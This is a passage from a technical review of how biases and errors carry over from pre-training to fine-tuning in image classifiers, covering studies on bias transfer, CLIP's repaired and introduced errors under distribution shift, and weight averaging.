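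REFINE has a clearer advantage for weak features like the bird's neck, because the second network can learn them without disturbing the pre-trained ones. But low gradients are still a problem if the pre-trained features already fit the training images. If feeders predict the species in the fine-tuning photographs, both methods will tend to keep using them because this lowers the training loss.

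## Biases that survive fine-tuning and how target data remove them

The bird feeder example did not show whether the network learned its false association from ImageNet or from the bird photographs. Changing only the pre-training data, as in the planted-feature test described earlier, can distinguish these two sources. Bias transfer occurs when a network pre-trained on biased images still depends more on the biased feature after fine-tuning than its control does. Here "bias" means a general dependence on some feature, which can affect thousands of images.

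### A yellow square on photographs of dogs

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, which span 118 classes, and left the labels unchanged. They pre-trained one ResNet-18 on this version and another on the original, then adapted both to a range of target collections that contained no squares. At test time they added the square and measured what they call the attack success rate:

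attack success rate = P(wrong with the square | right without it)

Across the target datasets, networks pre-trained on images with squares on the dogs failed more often under linear probing than those pre-trained on the original photographs. Full fine-tuning reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. However, ResNet-18 seems unusually susceptible to the bias. When Salman and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with other architectures, all of them inherited the bias under linear probing, but all resisted it better than ResNet-18 under full fine-tuning.

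Putting the square on more of the dog photographs made the pre-trained network more sensitive to it, but there was no clear trend after transfer to CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that the strength of the correlation doesn't matter for transfer, but the experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The square appeared only on dogs, so it predicted "dog" perfectly at every frequency. The experiment therefore varied only how common the cue was and didn't test whether its reliability matters.

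*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) varied how reliably a cue that people can hardly see predicted an image's class. The researchers defined 22 JPEG compression settings and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. They compressed each training image with its class's setting with probability p and with a random setting otherwise. As p rose, the features of a ResNet-50 depended more on compression and became more sensitive to resizing and camera model, which the experiment did not manipulate. When compression and class were strongly correlated, the features also became worse at identifying the classes in the original images. These tests used fixed features on ImageNet itself, and the paper leaves open how much of the sensitivity carries over to other tasks.

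Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding the square to random target training images from every class, so that it no longer predicted the class. This worked with full fine-tuning, but some of the bias remained with linear probing, probably because the square changes features that the final layer also needs to recognise the target classes. The layer then cannot ignore the square without losing useful information. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) partly supports this explanation. It found that most of the encoding of spurious features typically happens in earlier layers, which a linear probe leaves unchanged.

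### Biases in ordinary photographs

A yellow square is an artificial cue, so Salman and colleagues repeated the test with people as the cue. They pre-trained a network to tell dogs from cats using COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. In the biased version, people appeared with the dogs but not with the cats. The control version had no people. After either linear probing or full fine-tuning on 485 dogs and 485 cats, all without people, the network with biased pre-training was still highly sensitive to people in the picture.

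We would expect this result from the orthogonal-component theorem, because people never appear in the target images, so those images contain no evidence against the cue. To test the harder case, where the target set does contain such evidence, the researchers trained networks to classify faces in CelebA as young or old. The table gives the number of images in each group.

| Data | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
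|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased pre-training | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Unbiased pre-training | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Target, women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Target, 20% men | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Target, 50% men | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Gender does not predict age in any of the three target sets, and the last two include thousands of young men and old women, who contradict the bias. The network pre-trained on biased data was still more sensitive to gender than its control on all three sets, with both linear probing and full fine-tuning. This is the best-controlled test in the paper because the two pre-training sets have the same size, task and source and differ only in the link between age and gender.

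It is also a case where the linear theory fails. Gender varies in the last two target sets, so the target images alone would determine gender's weight in a linear classifier. One possible but untested explanation is that the pre-training task was also to judge age, so the network may have started fine-tuning with features that mix age and gender but already fit most of the target images. That would leave little gradient to separate age from gender.

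Salman and colleagues then looked for biases that ImageNet already contains. A chain-like pattern makes a network trained on ImageNet more likely to predict "chainlink fence", a yellow circle "tennis ball" and a hat "cowboy hat". When they overlaid these patterns on test images from other datasets, the fine-tuned networks' predictions became heavily skewed towards particular classes, but those of networks trained from scratch did not. The chain-like pattern had this effect on five datasets, including photographs of birds, flowers and food, none of which has a class for fences.

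This evidence is more realistic but weaker. The baseline networks were trained from scratch, so they lack everything that ImageNet provides, not only images of fences. A better control would be a network pre-trained on ImageNet without the fence class. An even spread of predictions on CIFAR-10 is also a poor sign of robustness. The test set has the same number of images in each class, so a perfect classifier and one that guesses at random would both spread their predictions evenly.

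### When gender features affect other tasks

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They study spurious correlations and under-representation separately, and always train all the weights of a ResNet-50.

To study spurious correlations, they pre-trained one network to tell men from women in CelebA and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They fine-tuned each network on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men. If a network often detects bags under the eyes of men who have none, but rarely makes this mistake with women, the difference is negative.

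The gender network ended up no more biased than the controls on seven of the 11 attributes, but more biased than all three on the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags). This comparison is less controlled than the one with young and old faces, because the networks differ in their whole pre-training task.

Two properties of the target task help explain which attributes were affected. Correlation level is the share of women among people who have the attribute, and salience is how much more easily a network learns gender than the attribute. In a regression on 22 observations, bias from the gender network increased with the strength of the correlation (coefficient 2.19, 95% interval 0.53 to 3.85) and with salience (1.30, interval 0.27 to 2.34). The intervals are wide, so the signs of the coefficients are more reliable than their sizes.

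The difference in bias between the gender network and the control also depended on the amount of target data. The two became equally biased at around 512 fine-tuning images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. Networks trained from scratch were less biased than either, but they were less accurate until the researchers used the full set of about 130,000 images.

More data did not always help, though. In a similar test on COCO, Wang and Russakovsky selected images in which the objects strongly predicted gender. Using 10,000 of these images instead of 1,000 widened the gap between the gender network and its control. They suggest that the network kept benefiting from the correlation because it was so strong.

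### Changing the correlation in the target data

A developer usually cannot change the pre-training data but can change the fine-tuning set. Wang and Russakovsky tested the effect of such changes on four pre-trained networks and one trained from scratch. They fixed the correlation level of the test images at 20% or 80% and varied the level in the fine-tuning images from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. To vary it, they either swapped in new images or reweighted existing ones.

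The table shows the results for eye bags with 1,024 fine-tuning images and a network pre-trained without labels using MoCo. Women make up 20% of the people with eye bags in the test images. "Gap" is the difference in false positive rates.

| Women among people with eye bags in fine-tuning | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
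| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

With new images, moving to 30% cut the gap by about 41% with no visible loss of AUC, and moving to 40% cut it by 89% but lowered AUC by 0.03. Reweighting had about the same effect on AUC but cut the gap by only 24% at 30% and 62% at 40%. With 128 fine-tuning images, the composition had to change more to get a similar effect.

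Results on COCO were noisier. For chairs, with 5,000 images, a network pre-trained on photographs of places kept its AUC of 0.84 when the correlation level rose from 20% to 40%, and the gap, already tiny, shrank from −0.024 to −0.002.

These results show that total bias fell, but they do not by themselves show that inherited bias fell. At a level of 20%, the fine-tuning images themselves link eye bags to men, so some of the −0.46 would appear with any starting weights. The MoCo network has no unbiased version to compare with. Repeating the correction with the gender network and its controls, and checking whether they converge, would show how much of the inherited bias disappears.

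The distinction may not matter much to a developer, since the gap shrinks whatever its source. The practical difficulty is finding the right composition. Wang and Russakovsky show that a good composition exists for each task they tried, but choosing it in advance would require validation images with gender labels.

### Groups missing from the pre-training data

Pre-training data can also under-represent part of a class. For example, a network may learn to recognise soap from pump bottles without ever being trained on images of bar soap. To imitate this, Wang and Russakovsky combined pairs of CelebA attributes into one class, such as blond and brown hair into "light hair". They pre-trained one network on only the first attribute and another on only the second, using a separate collection of faces, FairFace. They then fine-tuned both networks on the combined class. They measured bias by how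 much worse the first network did on the second attribute than the network pre-trained on that attribute.

Across 12 pairs, the first network's AUC was 0.124 lower with 128 fine-tuning images and 0.036 lower with 1,024. In both cases, the two attributes were equally common among the positive fine-tuning examples.

In the paper's original fine-tuning set, only 10% of the positive examples have the second attribute. When this share was raised to 30% for the first network but not for the second, the first network matched the second in 6 of the 12 attribute pairs with 128 images, and in 8 of 12 with 1,024. The supplement also reports the gap when both networks have the same target data. The averages across its three groups of attribute pairs are given below.

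| Positive examples with the second attribute | AUC gap, 128 images | AUC gap, 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Adding examples of the neglected attribute seems to reduce the effect of pre-training with 1,024 images, but not with 128. With 128 images, the better target data raise accuracy enough to make up for the missing pre-training, but the network that had the right pre-training keeps its advantage. These results are only suggestive because the individual averages have wide error margins (up to ±0.09).

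A more realistic test used Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection of photographs of objects. The fine-tuning set had 128 images, 90% from COCO, whose pictures come largely from richer regions, and 10% from Dollar Street. A network pre-trained on ImageNet had the right object among its top five predictions for 8.4% of the Dollar Street images, compared with 13.1% for one pre-trained on GeoDE, a collection designed to cover more of the world. Raising the Dollar Street share of the fine-tuning set to 20% increased the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%.

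That is a large gain from about 13 extra photographs, but all these accuracies are very low. Five random guesses among the test's 15 objects would include the right one a third of the time, so the networks presumably chose among many more classes. The paper also compares the improved ImageNet network only with the GeoDE network's original score, and the GeoDE network might have gained just as much from the extra photographs.

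### Whether the two papers conflict

Salman and colleagues stress that biases can persist even when the target set is designed to remove them, while Wang and Russakovsky emphasize that modest changes to the target set can correct them. The table compares their main results.

| Bias from pre-training | Target data | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square on dogs | No squares | Persists | Persists, but weaker |
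| Square on dogs | Squares on all classes | Partly persists | Disappears |
| People with dogs | No people | Persists | Persists |
| Gender with age | Women only | Persists | Persists |
| Gender with age | Men and women, balanced by age | Persists | Persists |
| Gender features | 1,024 faces | Not tested | Persists for 4 of 11 attributes |
| Gender features | About 500 to 4,000 faces | Not tested | Disappears for the two attributes followed |

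Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the conclusions probably differ because Salman and colleagues froze layers. This explanation fits the yellow-square bias, which disappeared only when all the weights could change, but not the age task, where the bias survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced images.

Several other differences could explain that result. Salman and colleagues used ResNet-18, the design that inherited the square bias most strongly. Their networks judged age in both stages, whereas the gender network had to learn a new task, which probably changed its features more. The two papers also measure different things. Salman and colleagues test for any remaining difference from an unbiased network, so even a small one would count as transfer. Wang and Russakovsky judge most of their corrections by whether the overall gap becomes small.

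The findings are compatible, and the disagreement is mainly about how much balancing can achieve. Both papers find that bias can survive full fine-tuning, and that counterexamples work better when all the weights can change or when there are many counterexamples. Retraining only the last layer can be enough in some settings, but the experiments Wang and Russakovsky cite for this used all 130,216 CelebA training images. Fine-tuning the biased age networks on target sets that go past balance, with more young men than young women, would test whether the remaining bias goes away.

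Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that, for language models, biases in the fine-tuning data explained group disparities better than biases in the pre-trained model did. However, simple changes to co-occurrence rates in the fine-tuning data did not help once a model had been pre-trained.

### Associations inside the network

Some studies look for inherited bias in a network's features instead of its errors. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Ray and colleagues, 2023) compares six networks' features for pairs of image groups, such as cars alone and cars with a man. It ranks the pairs by how similar their features are, before and after fine-tuning, and correlates the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that fine-tuning left the order unchanged.

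| Network | Pre-training | Fine-tuned on COCO | Fine-tuned on Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet with labels | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with labels | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| BiT | Larger ImageNet with labels | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | 400 million captioned images | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SimCLR | ImageNet without labels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| MoCo | ImageNet without labels | 0.37 | 0.27 |

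Five of the six scores are lower for Open Images than for the much smaller COCO, which agrees with the finding that more target data can overwrite what a network learned before. Ranjit and colleagues also conclude that large networks pre-trained with labels keep more of their biases. The evidence is weak, since SimCLR scored about as high as the ordinary ResNet-50, and the printed p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from only nine or twelve pairs.

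A high score does not mean that a gender bias survived fine-tuning. BiT scored 0.80 on COCO, but the bias in its features for cars did not persist. They were closer to "car with man" than to "car with woman" before fine-tuning and about equally close to both afterwards. Much of the ranking reflects ordinary visual similarity between pictures.

The paper's association tests are more informative, and show that fine-tuning can both add and remove stereotypes. They check whether a network represents one object as closer to men and another as closer to women. Before fine-tuning on Open Images, ResNet-50 and SimCLR did not significantly associate cars with men and fashion with women, but afterwards all six networks did. When surfboards replaced cars in the test, MoCo had a significant association before fine-tuning but not after.

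*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined how a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet processes chest X-rays. Before any training on X-rays, one of its 144 attention heads (small units that each select which parts of the image to combine) focused on the text in the top left corner in 123 of 200 X-rays. After full fine-tuning, it still did so in 121 of those 123. This fits the possibility, raised by the metal token in Zech and colleagues' X-rays, that features learned from photographs already respond strongly to small high-contrast marks. However, attention is an internal measure and needs to be checked against the model's predictions.

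But the head may have no effect on diagnoses. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched it off in a fine-tuned X-ray classifier, 5% of predictions changed, and they changed about as often on images where the head had not attended to the corner as on images where it had. Switching off two more heads gave the same pattern. The researchers argue that other parts of the network carry the same signal, but it is equally possible that the classifier made little use of the text. They erased the text from the images but measured the effect on attention. Counting how many diagnoses changed after the text was erased would distinguish the two explanations.

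### Label noise, class imbalance and released models

A network could also inherit errors from wrong labels in its pre-training data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, changed 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of ImageNet's labels at random, pre-trained a ResNet-50 on each version and trained linear probes on 14 target tasks. They repeated the experiment with a CLIP-style network, swapping captions instead of changing labels. A little noise (5% or 10%) slightly improved average accuracy on ordinary test images, and more noise reduced it. Even 5% noise reduced accuracy on shifted images, such as sketches shown to a probe trained on photographs.

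Chen and colleagues' explanation is that noise spreads the features over more dimensions. A small spread helps separate new classes, but the strongest directions, which transfer best to other kinds of image, become weaker. Since they froze the features, the experiment provides little evidence about full fine-tuning. Testing only on ordinary images could also favour the network with noisier pre-training and miss its weakness on shifted images.

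Uneven class sizes in the pre-training data can also have a lasting effect. *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025) studied methods that train only a small number of weights, and found that imbalance inherited from pre-training mattered more than imbalance in the target data. This seems to contradict Wang and Russakovsky's results on under-representation, but they trained every weight, and leaving most weights fixed also preserved more bias in the yellow-square experiment.

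Comparisons of released models are harder to interpret because the models differ in many ways at once. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) found that fine-tuning generally reduced differences between age and gender groups for one model and increased them for others. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) found that the social biases of 29 CLIP models did not consistently predict bias after further training on captioning and answering questions about images. This training made the models' features more alike, whatever their starting point.

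Pre-training can also protect against a bias in the target data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from cats on a dataset where the animals' colour was a misleading clue. The network trained from scratch relied more on colour, and the one pre-trained on ImageNet relied more on the animal. ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so this is a favourable case for pre-training. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found a similar but smaller effect. ImageNet pre-training made networks depend somewhat on where objects appear in the image, but after fine-tuning they depended on position slightly less than networks trained from scratch.

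## Errors that fine-tuning repairs and errors it introduces

The studies of bias above mostly compared fine-tuned networks with each other. With a zero-shot classifier such as CLIP, researchers can instead test the model on the same images before and after fine-tuning, then sort the images into four groups by whether the model classified them correctly each time.

| | Right after fine-tuning | Wrong after fine-tuning |
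|---|---|---|
| Right before | Kept | Introduced error |
| Wrong before | Repaired error | Remaining error |

The change in accuracy depends on only two of these groups:

accuracy after − accuracy before = repaired share − introduced share

A gain of 10 points in accuracy can mean that fine-tuning repaired errors on 10% of the images and introduced none, or that it repaired errors on 25% and introduced errors on 15%. Let a₀ be the accuracy before fine-tuning and a₁ the accuracy after it. The share of images with introduced errors is at least a₀ − a₁ if accuracy fell, and at least zero otherwise. It cannot exceed a₀ or 1 − a₁, because each of these images was classified correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly after it.

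These limits are often wide. In one case below, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rises from 68.35% to 81.30%. The 50,000 validation images could then include anywhere from 0 to 9,350 new errors. If the errors before and after were independent, there would be about 6,390 new errors.

Some new errors are also noise. Results from the clip-art networks suggest that a second fine-tuning run would introduce errors on a partly different set of images. Only repeated runs can separate these random errors from the ones that fine-tuning reliably introduces.

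### Which weight changes repair errors

*Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* tracked CLIP's original errors through fine-tuning in five settings, including one with synthetic financial charts. The researchers trained only the last six blocks of CLIP's image network and kept the class descriptions fixed. Each block has an attention step and an MLP, a small network that processes each part of the image separately.

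To see which weight changes mattered, they edited the fine-tuned network in two ways. Reversion restores one group of weights to its pre-trained values and keeps all the other changes. Retention keeps the changes in one group and restores everything else. The paper summarises retention by the share of the accuracy gain that survives:

recovery = (accuracy with only these changes − accuracy before) / (accuracy after − accuracy before)

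In the table, "attention" means the weights that determine what information an attention step passes on. All columns except the last are percentages. The last is calculated from the paper's counts, as explained below.

| Setting | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recovery, attention only | Recovery, MLP only | Old errors that both correct | New errors, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 13.6 | 98.5 | 80.8 | 98.9 | 78.9 | 2 of 780 images |
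| Flowers | 78.7 | 99.0 | 54.7 | 86.2 | 52.1 | 9 of 2,000 |
| Satellite images | 47.0 | 97.7 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.4 | 12 of 2,000 |
| Aircraft | 31.1 | 74.3 | 42.8 | 68.2 | 25.0 | 269 of 2,000 |
| Flowers, smaller CLIP | 69.7 | 97.4 | 43.8 | 80.8 | 39.8 | 15 of 2,000 |

Reversion and retention can suggest opposite conclusions about the same weights. On the charts, restoring the attention weights to their pre-trained values did not lower accuracy, yet keeping only the attention changes raised it from 13.6% to 82.2%. The attention and MLP changes could each repair most of the same errors, so the attention changes were unnecessary for accuracy when the others were kept. They were not entirely redundant, because removing them reduced the correct class's average lead over its closest rival from 7.6 to 6.1, which accuracy does not measure. The attention and MLP changes overlapped less on aircraft,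 the hardest task, where restoring the attention weights lowered accuracy by 6.1 points and restoring the MLPs lowered it by 12.7.

The repairs are also spread widely over the weights. Randomly selected weight changes, equal in number to the attention changes, recovered 26% to 61% of the improvement in the loss. The attention changes recovered 48% to 82%, and in every setting they recovered more than any of the ten random selections.

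The two partial networks made some of the same errors as well as some of the same repairs. On 448 of the 1,379 aircraft that CLIP originally got wrong, both networks gave the same wrong answer. This suggests that the errors have a common cause, although the answers could also match because some aircraft types look nearly identical.

The paper does not report how many images CLIP got right before fine-tuning and wrong afterwards, but its counts give an upper limit. On the charts, the fully fine-tuned network made 12 errors. At least 10 were on images that CLIP had already got wrong, so at most two were new. By the same reasoning, in four of the five settings fine-tuning introduced errors on at most 2% of the images CLIP had got right. On aircraft the limit is 269 of 621, which is too high to be useful. The published data include predictions for every image, so an exact count should be easy.

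An exact count would still cover only ordinary test images, since none of the five tests involves a deployment shift. The researchers also did not trace new errors to particular weights, though their method would suit that well. One could take the images that the model misclassifies only after fine-tuning, restore the attention weights or the MLPs to their pre-trained values, and count how many images the model then classifies correctly.

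### Gains and losses on different test sets

Fine-tuning can greatly reduce accuracy when the test images differ from the fine-tuning images. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, fine-tuned a CLIP vision transformer on ImageNet and tested it on several related image collections. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the limits on introduced errors that follow from it, as a share of all test images.

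| Test set | Before | After | Change | Introduced errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.35 | 81.30 | +12.95 | 0 to 18.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.90 | 70.60 | +8.70 | 0 to 29.4% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.30 | 45.10 | −3.20 | 3.2 to 48.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.60 | 65.60 | −12.00 | 12.0 to 34.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.10 | 36.60 | −13.50 | 13.5 to 50.1% |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but testing only on those datasets would miss the errors it introduced on ImageNet-R. Of every 100 ImageNet-R images, the classifier got at least 12 right before fine-tuning and wrong afterward, and more if fine-tuning also corrected some errors.

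Two other groups ran similar experiments. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), not the group behind the parameter-transfer theory above, tested four CLIP models in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*. The next table gives the change in accuracy from zero-shot use to full fine-tuning, in percentage points. In the model names, B and L stand for base and large, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides an image into.

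| Study | CLIP model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | +13.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 | −12.0 | −13.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | +12.9 | +8.7 | −2.5 | −11.7 | −13.9 |
| Aminbeidokhti and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | +15.5 | +11.9 | +0.5 | −11.4 | −11.6 |
| Chopra and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | +11.5 | +7.3 | +1.9 | −8.0 | −10.2 |
| Yuan and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | +12.8 | +8.5 | −2.7 | −12.2 | −11.3 |
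| Yuan and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | +9.7 | +6.9 | −2.8 | −7.6 | −14.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | ResNet-50 | +16.4 | +11.6 | −2.0 | −10.2 | −5.4 |

Fine-tuning raises accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and lowers it on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A in every row. On ImageNet-Sketch, the change is small and its sign depends on the training recipe. The 1.9-point rise on Sketch may be a reporting error, because the paper prints the same accuracy (43.34%) for another method in the next row.

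The losses on ImageNet-R fit the theory of feature distortion, in which fine-tuning most harms performance on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. The losses on ImageNet-A are harder to explain this way because its images are ordinary photographs. However, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 misclassified all of them, and fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet may make it more like such networks and so more likely to share their errors. One could test this by measuring κ between CLIP and a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images, before and after fine-tuning CLIP.

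Fine-tuning can improve accuracy under a deployment shift. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on wildlife photographs and tested it on images from cameras at new locations. The ViT-B/16 model classified 15.2% of these images correctly before fine-tuning and 64.1% afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore repaired errors on at least 48.9% of the images and introduced errors on at most 15.2%, the share CLIP had originally classified correctly.

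### Robustness during fine-tuning

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data instead of only at the end. The researchers fine-tuned several networks pre-trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned large ResNets on ImageNet after pre-training them on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images. In the pre-trained networks, effective robustness rose at first and then faded, even though accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images kept rising. Networks trained from scratch never had much effective robustness.

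By the end of fine-tuning, the largest JFT network had lost its advantage on ImageNet-V2 but kept part of its advantage on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in varied scenes. Changing the learning rate or the loss function, or training only the last layer instead of the full network, made little difference.

The paper's fitted line for ImageNet-V2 can be applied to the CLIP figures above:

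logit(V2 accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

where logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)). Before fine-tuning, the line predicts 55.5% on ImageNet-V2 and CLIP scored 61.9%, so its effective robustness was 6.4 points. After fine-tuning, the line predicts 70.4% and CLIP scored 70.6%, which leaves only 0.2 points.

Almost all the effective robustness disappeared, even though accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rose by 8.7 points. A model can therefore lose effective robustness without making any new errors, if fine-tuning repairs fewer errors on the shifted images than the line predicts. Here it repaired a net 8.7% of images instead of 14.9%. But on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A accuracy fell, so fine-tuning must have introduced new errors.

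#### Which images are difficult

A weaker ImageNet network is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong, as if images had the same order of difficulty for all standard networks. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* found that the JFT network at its peak of effective robustness and zero-shot CLIP both broke this pattern more often than any standard network did. After full fine-tuning, the JFT network followed the pattern.

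After CLIP's final layer was newly trained, its errors were closer to the usual pattern but still departed from it, even though its effective robustness was near zero. A network can therefore lie on the usual trend line between accuracy before and after a distribution shift and still fail on different images from the other networks on that line.

The researchers also looked at the 4.8% of ImageNet test images that none of the standard networks classified correctly. The JFT network at its peak got 237 of them right (about 10%), and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. The 237 images came from 198 classes, with at most three from any class, and the researchers found no pattern in them. They suggest that pre-training on larger and more varied data changes which images are harder or easier for a network.

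That is plausible, but Guo's results suggest that many images every network gets "wrong" are mislabelled. Some of the 237 successes may therefore be predictions that match a wrong label, and checking the labels would show how many.

The difficulty of the fine-tuning images also affects effective robustness. When the researchers fine-tuned on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, effective robustness peaked higher than with 5,000 random ones, and with the 5,000 easiest it peaked lower. This is perhaps because the hard images resemble those in the shifted test set, CIFAR-10.1, or because they are more varied. But training on only hard images lowered the final accuracy, and no schedule that changed the difficulty during training kept both the higher peak in robustness and the higher final accuracy.

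Researchers also tried to preserve effective robustness by continuing to train on some of the pre-training data. When a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 reached 92% accuracy on that dataset, its ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the model retained no more of its effective robustness than it did without them.

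### Averaging the weights before and after

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to undo many of the new errors while keeping most of the repairs. They fine-tune the model as usual and then average its weights θ₁ with the zero-shot weights θ₀:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α between 0 and 1

The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than the original. They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the images the classifier will be used on.

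As with the fine-tuned networks that Neyshabur and colleagues mixed, accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

In the simplest case, fine-tuning changes only the final layer. The scores are then linear in the weights, so averaging the two models' weights is the same as averaging their scores. The table shows invented scores for two images of a barn, with α = 0.5.

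| Image | Zero-shot barn / church | Fine-tuned barn / church | Average barn / church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 8 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 6 / 5 |
| Photograph | 5 / 6 | 9 / 4 | 7 / 5 |

On the drawing, the zero-shot model prefers "barn" by 3 and the fine-tuned model prefers "church" by 1, so the zero-shot model prevails and the average undoes an introduced error. On the photograph, the fine-tuned model has the larger lead, and the average keeps its repair. In general, when two classes are in contention and α is 0.5, the model with the larger lead prevails. (With more classes, one that both models rank second can also win.)

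Averaging therefore helps if, when only one model is right, its lead tends to be larger than the wrong model's lead. If the fine-tuned model were very confident in its new errors, the average would keep them. Wortsman and colleagues report that a key property in their final-layer experiments is that the two models' predictions complement each other. When all the weights change, averaging the weights is no longer the same as averaging the scores. Wortsman and colleagues describe the link between the loss along the line connecting the two models' weights and errors on shifted images as an open problem.

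Full fine-tuning followed by averaging beat earlier methods by 4 to 6 points on five shifted versions of ImageNet and raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. On six further shifts, α = 0.5 improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points, with the largest gain on video frames. It never lowered accuracy on the ordinary images by more than 0.3 points.

Averaging also makes the outcome less dependent on training settings. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in these settings greatly altered accuracy on shifted images, and that they could not identify the best settings from accuracy on ordinary images. For example, a larger learning rate could raise accuracy on ordinary images but greatly lower it on shifted ones.

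#### How many new errors remain

In tests by Chopra and colleagues, the averaged ViT-B/16 scored 82.5% on ImageNet, 73.1% on ImageNet-V2 and 51.6% on Sketch, better than both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model. It scored 75.1% on ImageNet-R and 47.6% on ImageNet-A, recovering about four fifths of the accuracy that fine-tuning had lost. But on each of these last two sets, the zero-shot model was right and the averaged model wrong on at least 2.5% of the images.

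With the ViT-B/32, averaging restored ImageNet-A accuracy to 32.6%, close to zero-shot CLIP's 32.7%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.7 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of α probably explains both results. The average lies a fraction α of the way from the pre-trained weights to the fine-tuned ones. The reported relative distance from the pre-trained weights is 0.38 for the fine-tuned model and 0.08 for the averaged one. If both figures come from the same fine-tuned network, α was about 0.2, well below the recommended 0.5.

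Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned models cannot repair an error that both make. When Chopra and colleagues made tiny adversarial changes to the ImageNet images, zero-shot CLIP, the fine-tuned model and the average of the two all scored 0%. CLIP's features were already fragile before fine-tuning, and neither ordinary fine-tuning nor averaging fixed this.

Averaging also does not always combine well with other ways of fine-tuning. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) averaged zero-shot CLIP with a model fine-tuned by its own method and found that this may not improve accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images at once. It instead proposes using the averaged model as a teacher whose outputs guide the fine-tuning.

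### Constraining outputs or imitating an ensemble

Averaging corrects a model after fine-tuning. Several later methods try to prevent the new errors during training. Yuan and colleagues argue that keeping the weights or features close to their old values is only an indirect way to preserve a model's behaviour, since a small change in the weights can greatly change the outputs. They constrain the outputs instead. Let f₀ be the pre-trained model, f the model in training, x an image and x′ a randomly altered copy of it. The loss is

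classification loss on x + λ₁ |f(x′) − f₀(x′)|² + λ₂ KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

The λ₁ term penalises outputs on the altered images that differ from the pre-trained model's. These images stand in for the unknown shifted ones. The λ₂ term penalises different predictions for an image and its altered copy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

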